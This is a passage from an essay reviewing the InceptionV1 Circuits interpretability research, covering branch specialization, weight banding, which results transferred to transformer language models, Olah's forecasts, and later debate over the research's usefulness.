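In mixed3b, the five-by-five branch has a fifth of the neurons but all 30 of the features related to curves. The researchers presumably noticed these groups before calculating the odds, which makes the odds weaker evidence, but chance is still a very poor explanation. Filter size may explain part of the pattern but can't easily explain all of it, because mixed3b and the neighbouring layer have fairly similar features, yet their five-by-five branches specialize in different things.

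The branches may only reveal a division that would exist without them. InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers have no branches, so Voss and colleagues looked for the strongest patterns in the sizes of the weights between them. The first separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They predicted that a network with four branches would also divide by level of detail, and a small test network appeared to do so.

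Bozoukov later extended this work to deeper layers, but still in InceptionV1. Attention heads arguably count as branches too, since the heads in one layer run in parallel and can't use each other's outputs. But language researchers had already found heads with distinct roles in 2019, so they did not need the vision result to start looking for such heads.

### Stripes in the last layer

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the final convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, where the weights vary from top to bottom but hardly from left to right. Ludwig Schubert discovered the pattern by accident and thought it was a bug. The researchers made the stripes visible by compressing each neuron's weights to three numbers per position and drawing these as red, green and blue, a technique that *Visualizing Weights* explains.

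The likely cause is global average pooling, a step near the end of many vision networks that replaces each channel's map with its average. For a map of 7 × 7 positions, this is

y = (1/49) Σ a(p),

summed over all positions p. If a channel has an activation of 49 at one position and zero elsewhere, y is 1 wherever that position is. The average loses the location, and Petrov and colleagues suggest that the last filters encode vertical position beforehand to preserve some of it. Vertical position is useful in photographs, where the sky, for instance, is usually above the ground.

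They tested this on a simplified network. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the global average pooling, the stripes disappeared, although the next layer then needed 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. AlexNet, which has no global average pooling, has no stripes either. They were surprised that when they averaged only along each row, the stripes vanished from the last layer but were clearly visible in the one before. The main results also held in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept its stripes without the pooling, so the explanation is incomplete.

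A GPT-type model does not average over positions before predicting the next token, and text has no vertical axis. The finding therefore has no obvious counterpart in such a model, even though the experiments behind it were good.

### What happened to the results of 2020 and 2021

Distill lists nine articles in the Circuits thread. The table sorts their main results by what each depends on.

| Result | What it depends on | What happened in language models |
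|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Activations that form a space | Became the basis of sparse autoencoders, with some doubts about curved features |
| Superposition | More useful features than dimensions | Became more central than it had been in vision |
| Circuits | Features and the weights between them | Survived with a changed definition |
| Standards of evidence, such as artificial inputs and handwritten weights | Access to a network's inputs and weights | Mostly carried over, but handwritten weights remained rare |
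| Feature visualization | Inputs that can change in tiny steps | Needed a new search method |
| Pictures of weights | Factoring works on any table, but the pictures need a grid of positions | The grids have no direct equivalent |
| Equivariance | Symmetries in images, such as rotation | Survived mainly as a loose analogy |
| Branch specialization | Parallel parts with limited communication | Possible parallel in attention heads |
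| Weight banding | Pooling, and photographs with a top and a bottom | No obvious counterpart |
| Neuron catalogue | The weights of InceptionV1 | Did not carry over |

Even the most general concepts, such as the circuit, needed revision. In their 2020 glossary, Olah and colleagues limited circuits to connections between features in adjacent layers, but a transformer's residual stream connects every layer to all later ones.

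The table also shows that more than the architecture changed. The move from InceptionV1 to GPT-type models replaced convolution with attention, images with text, and a small network with much larger ones. The change to text was the main problem for feature visualization. It was probably also the main problem for equivariance, because a sentence can't be rotated like a photograph. Weight banding depended on both the pooling and the photographs. Vision transformers help to separate these causes because they process images with a different architecture. However, researchers have not repeated the whole Circuits programme on one.

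### Forecasts and outcomes

"Zoom In" warned that without universality, researchers would have to hope that important models "stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this to anatomy in a world where every species had unrelated organs, and people might seriously study only humans and a few domestic animals. They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. The middle case is a fair description of what happened, but it is so broad that almost any outcome would have fitted it.

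The warning about changing models is more useful, because it says when an architecture-level bet pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge of one architecture is worth 3 units a year while important models use it, and that the chance of replacement after each year is p. Its expected total value is

3/p,

which is 6 if p is ½ and 30 if p is 0.1. A general method worth 1 unit a year for 20 years is the better bet at p = ½ and the worse one at p = 0.1.

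Researchers who studied transformers have been luckier than those who studied InceptionV1. The leading language models changed every year, but most of them remained transformers, so the QK and OV analysis from 2021 was still useful for studying Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Architecture-specific research begun in 2021 therefore held up much better than such research begun in 2018, and this would have been hard to predict.

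Two technical forecasts held up well. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested dealing with polysemantic neurons by "unfolding" a network into one with pure features, or by training networks that had no such neurons. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders roughly follow the first suggestion, and the redesigned neurons of 2022 followed the second. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues argued that the blocks of a ResNet act partly like parallel branches whose outputs are added together, so its residual stream might be "unusually polysemantic". Eight months later, Elhage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about transformers. Voss and colleagues' advice to pay close attention to the units inside the blocks worked less well, because MLP neurons also turned out to be hard to interpret.

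Olah's expectations in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours were partly right. He saw no fundamental reason for circuit analysis to fail on language models, and after some preliminary work on simple circuits, he said that it "seems quite easy". He expected to find features as neurons in the MLP layers, and thought the main change would be including attention heads in the analysis.

Contrary to Olah's expectation, attention heads gave the group its first clear results, and the familiar-looking neurons slowed its progress. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues still thought the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons. By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had replaced neurons with learned directions. Olah had already worried in the interview about features hidden "between the neurons".

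He also hoped that larger models would have crisper features and that motifs would make circuits much simpler, as equivariance had done for curves. The evidence on crisper features is mixed at best. Automated descriptions of neurons did worse on larger models, although sparse autoencoders found many recognizable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. No motif has simplified a well-known language circuit nearly as much as equivariance simplified curve circuits.

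Olah preferred ways of scaling the analysis that left the understanding to people. He worried that automating it would mean combining several immature ideas, but called automation a good fallback. Two years later, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2.

### Was it worth starting with an easy network?

The best argument for starting with InceptionV1 is that its clean car neuron made superposition easier to notice. Clean neurons are rarer in language models, so someone who started there would have been less likely to see a feature both before and after it was mixed with others. Olah gave another reason in the interview. He wanted to show that people could understand any part of a neural network at all, so that society would have a reason to invest in scaling up the work.

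Neither argument shows that the vision work was necessary. Arora and colleagues had already proposed, in language research, that word embeddings combine several meanings. By 2020, language researchers were also studying transformers' attention heads and using activation patching. A group that joined them then might have found induction heads earlier, with better tools and fewer later disputes about rediscovery. The vision work took a small group about three years, much of it spent on a model that few people now use.

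Olah worked on both projects, so some ideas may have carried over because he believed in them and knew how to use them. Researchers without his background might have made equally good progress with other concepts, and we can't know which path would have been faster.

People also remember the approaches that worked. By 2021, Olah had been studying interpretability on and off for about seven years. He had tried using ideas from topology to describe how networks bend their data, but this did not scale beyond trivial networks. He had also tried compressing activations into a few dimensions, which did not work well for him. Counting these attempts as method-level bets would make the record of such bets look worse. A single move between two architectures also can't establish a success rate for either kind of bet.

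### The argument over usefulness

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 already disagreed somewhat about whether their work should improve models. Petrov and colleagues wrote that real understanding ought to help people design better networks. They were unsure whether anyone had yet done this with significant success, and thought the lack of clear success hinted at serious limitations in their work. Olah said in the same year that he partly liked that his research had generally not made models more capable, because this kept the work focused on safety.

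Researchers have since come under more pressure to show that their work is useful. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many mechanistic interpretability researchers belong to the AI alignment community, where some people question the value of the work. Charities connected to that community have given millions of dollars in grants, and Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of this support could disappear if the community turns against the research.

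In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, announced a more pragmatic strategy. The team would start from concrete safety problems instead of aiming to reverse engineer whole models, try simple methods first, and judge progress by results on measurable tasks. This is a cautious approach to choosing methods, because a team not committed to one technique loses less when that technique fails.

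Researchers risk finding only what they have a task for. Olah's best example came from CLIP, where about 5% of the last layer turned out to be about geography. He said he would never have guessed this beforehand, and a test designed around expected features would probably have missed it. He also compared small, well-understood circuits to axioms in mathematics, which people don't need in every discussion but can return to when they disagree. That is a good reason to fund some basic research, but it doesn't show how much to fund, and the research is worth little if nobody manages to build on it.

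Several groups still pursue the more ambitious goal of a fairly complete account of a model. OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers and Goodfire's on parameter decomposition both have this aim, but so far only for small models. In 2021, Olah recommended a portfolio of research agendas, hoping at least one would work. He was more than 50% optimistic about his own, and his greatest fear was that it would not scale.

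Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, and agents, which act over many steps, make the choice harder again. Most still use transformers, so knowledge of attention heads remains relevant. But an attribution graph explains the prediction of one token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. An agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. In 2026, researchers applied probes and activation patching to hidden states from written reasoning, which suggests that researchers can at least try the general methods without starting over. Olah had expected systems that work through possible futures, such as the Go program AlphaGo, to be "very interestingly different" to study, but not necessarily harder.
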